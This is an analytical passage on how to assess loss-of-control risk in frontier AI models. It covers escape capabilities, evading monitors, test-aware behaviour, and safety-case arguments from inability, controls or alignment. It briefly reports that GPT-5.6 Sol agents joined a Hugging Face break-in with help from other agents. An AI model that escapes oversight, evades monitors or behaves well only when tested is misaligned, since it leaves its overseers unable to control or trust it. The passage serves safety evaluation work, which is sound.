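The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that risks from autonomous behaviour "lack established assessment frameworks". Apollo Research divides loss of control into three degrees, which it calls deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Such a scale helps officials describe and prepare for an outcome, but testers need something they can measure in a new model before the outcome occurs.

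An agent that escapes control must be able to work for a long time without help, evade the people and systems monitoring it, and reach something worth damaging. It must also behave in a way its operators would not accept. Testers can measure the first two abilities, at least roughly. Access depends on who deploys the model. Behaviour is the hardest to measure, because a model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's exploratory tiers for loss of control cover only the abilities.

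METR suggests a more practical approach in its template, but only for models that can automate AI research. Before using such a model internally, a company must argue that the model will not cause unacceptable harm, for one of three reasons: it lacks the ability, the company's controls would stop it, or it is aligned well enough not to try. Inability is the easiest of the three to test, because a short time horizon is fairly good evidence of it.

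A time horizon could therefore be useful within the loss-of-control category. It can't show how likely an escape is, but it can help show when a company can no longer credibly argue that its model is incapable of escaping. From then on, the company would need evidence about its controls or the model's alignment, and the matching safeguards would be monitoring and limits on access.

A company may have to give up the argument from inability early. By METR's usual method, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was well short of a working week when its agents joined the Hugging Face break-in. They had help from other agents, but a company that waited for a week-long horizon before giving up the argument would still have waited too long.
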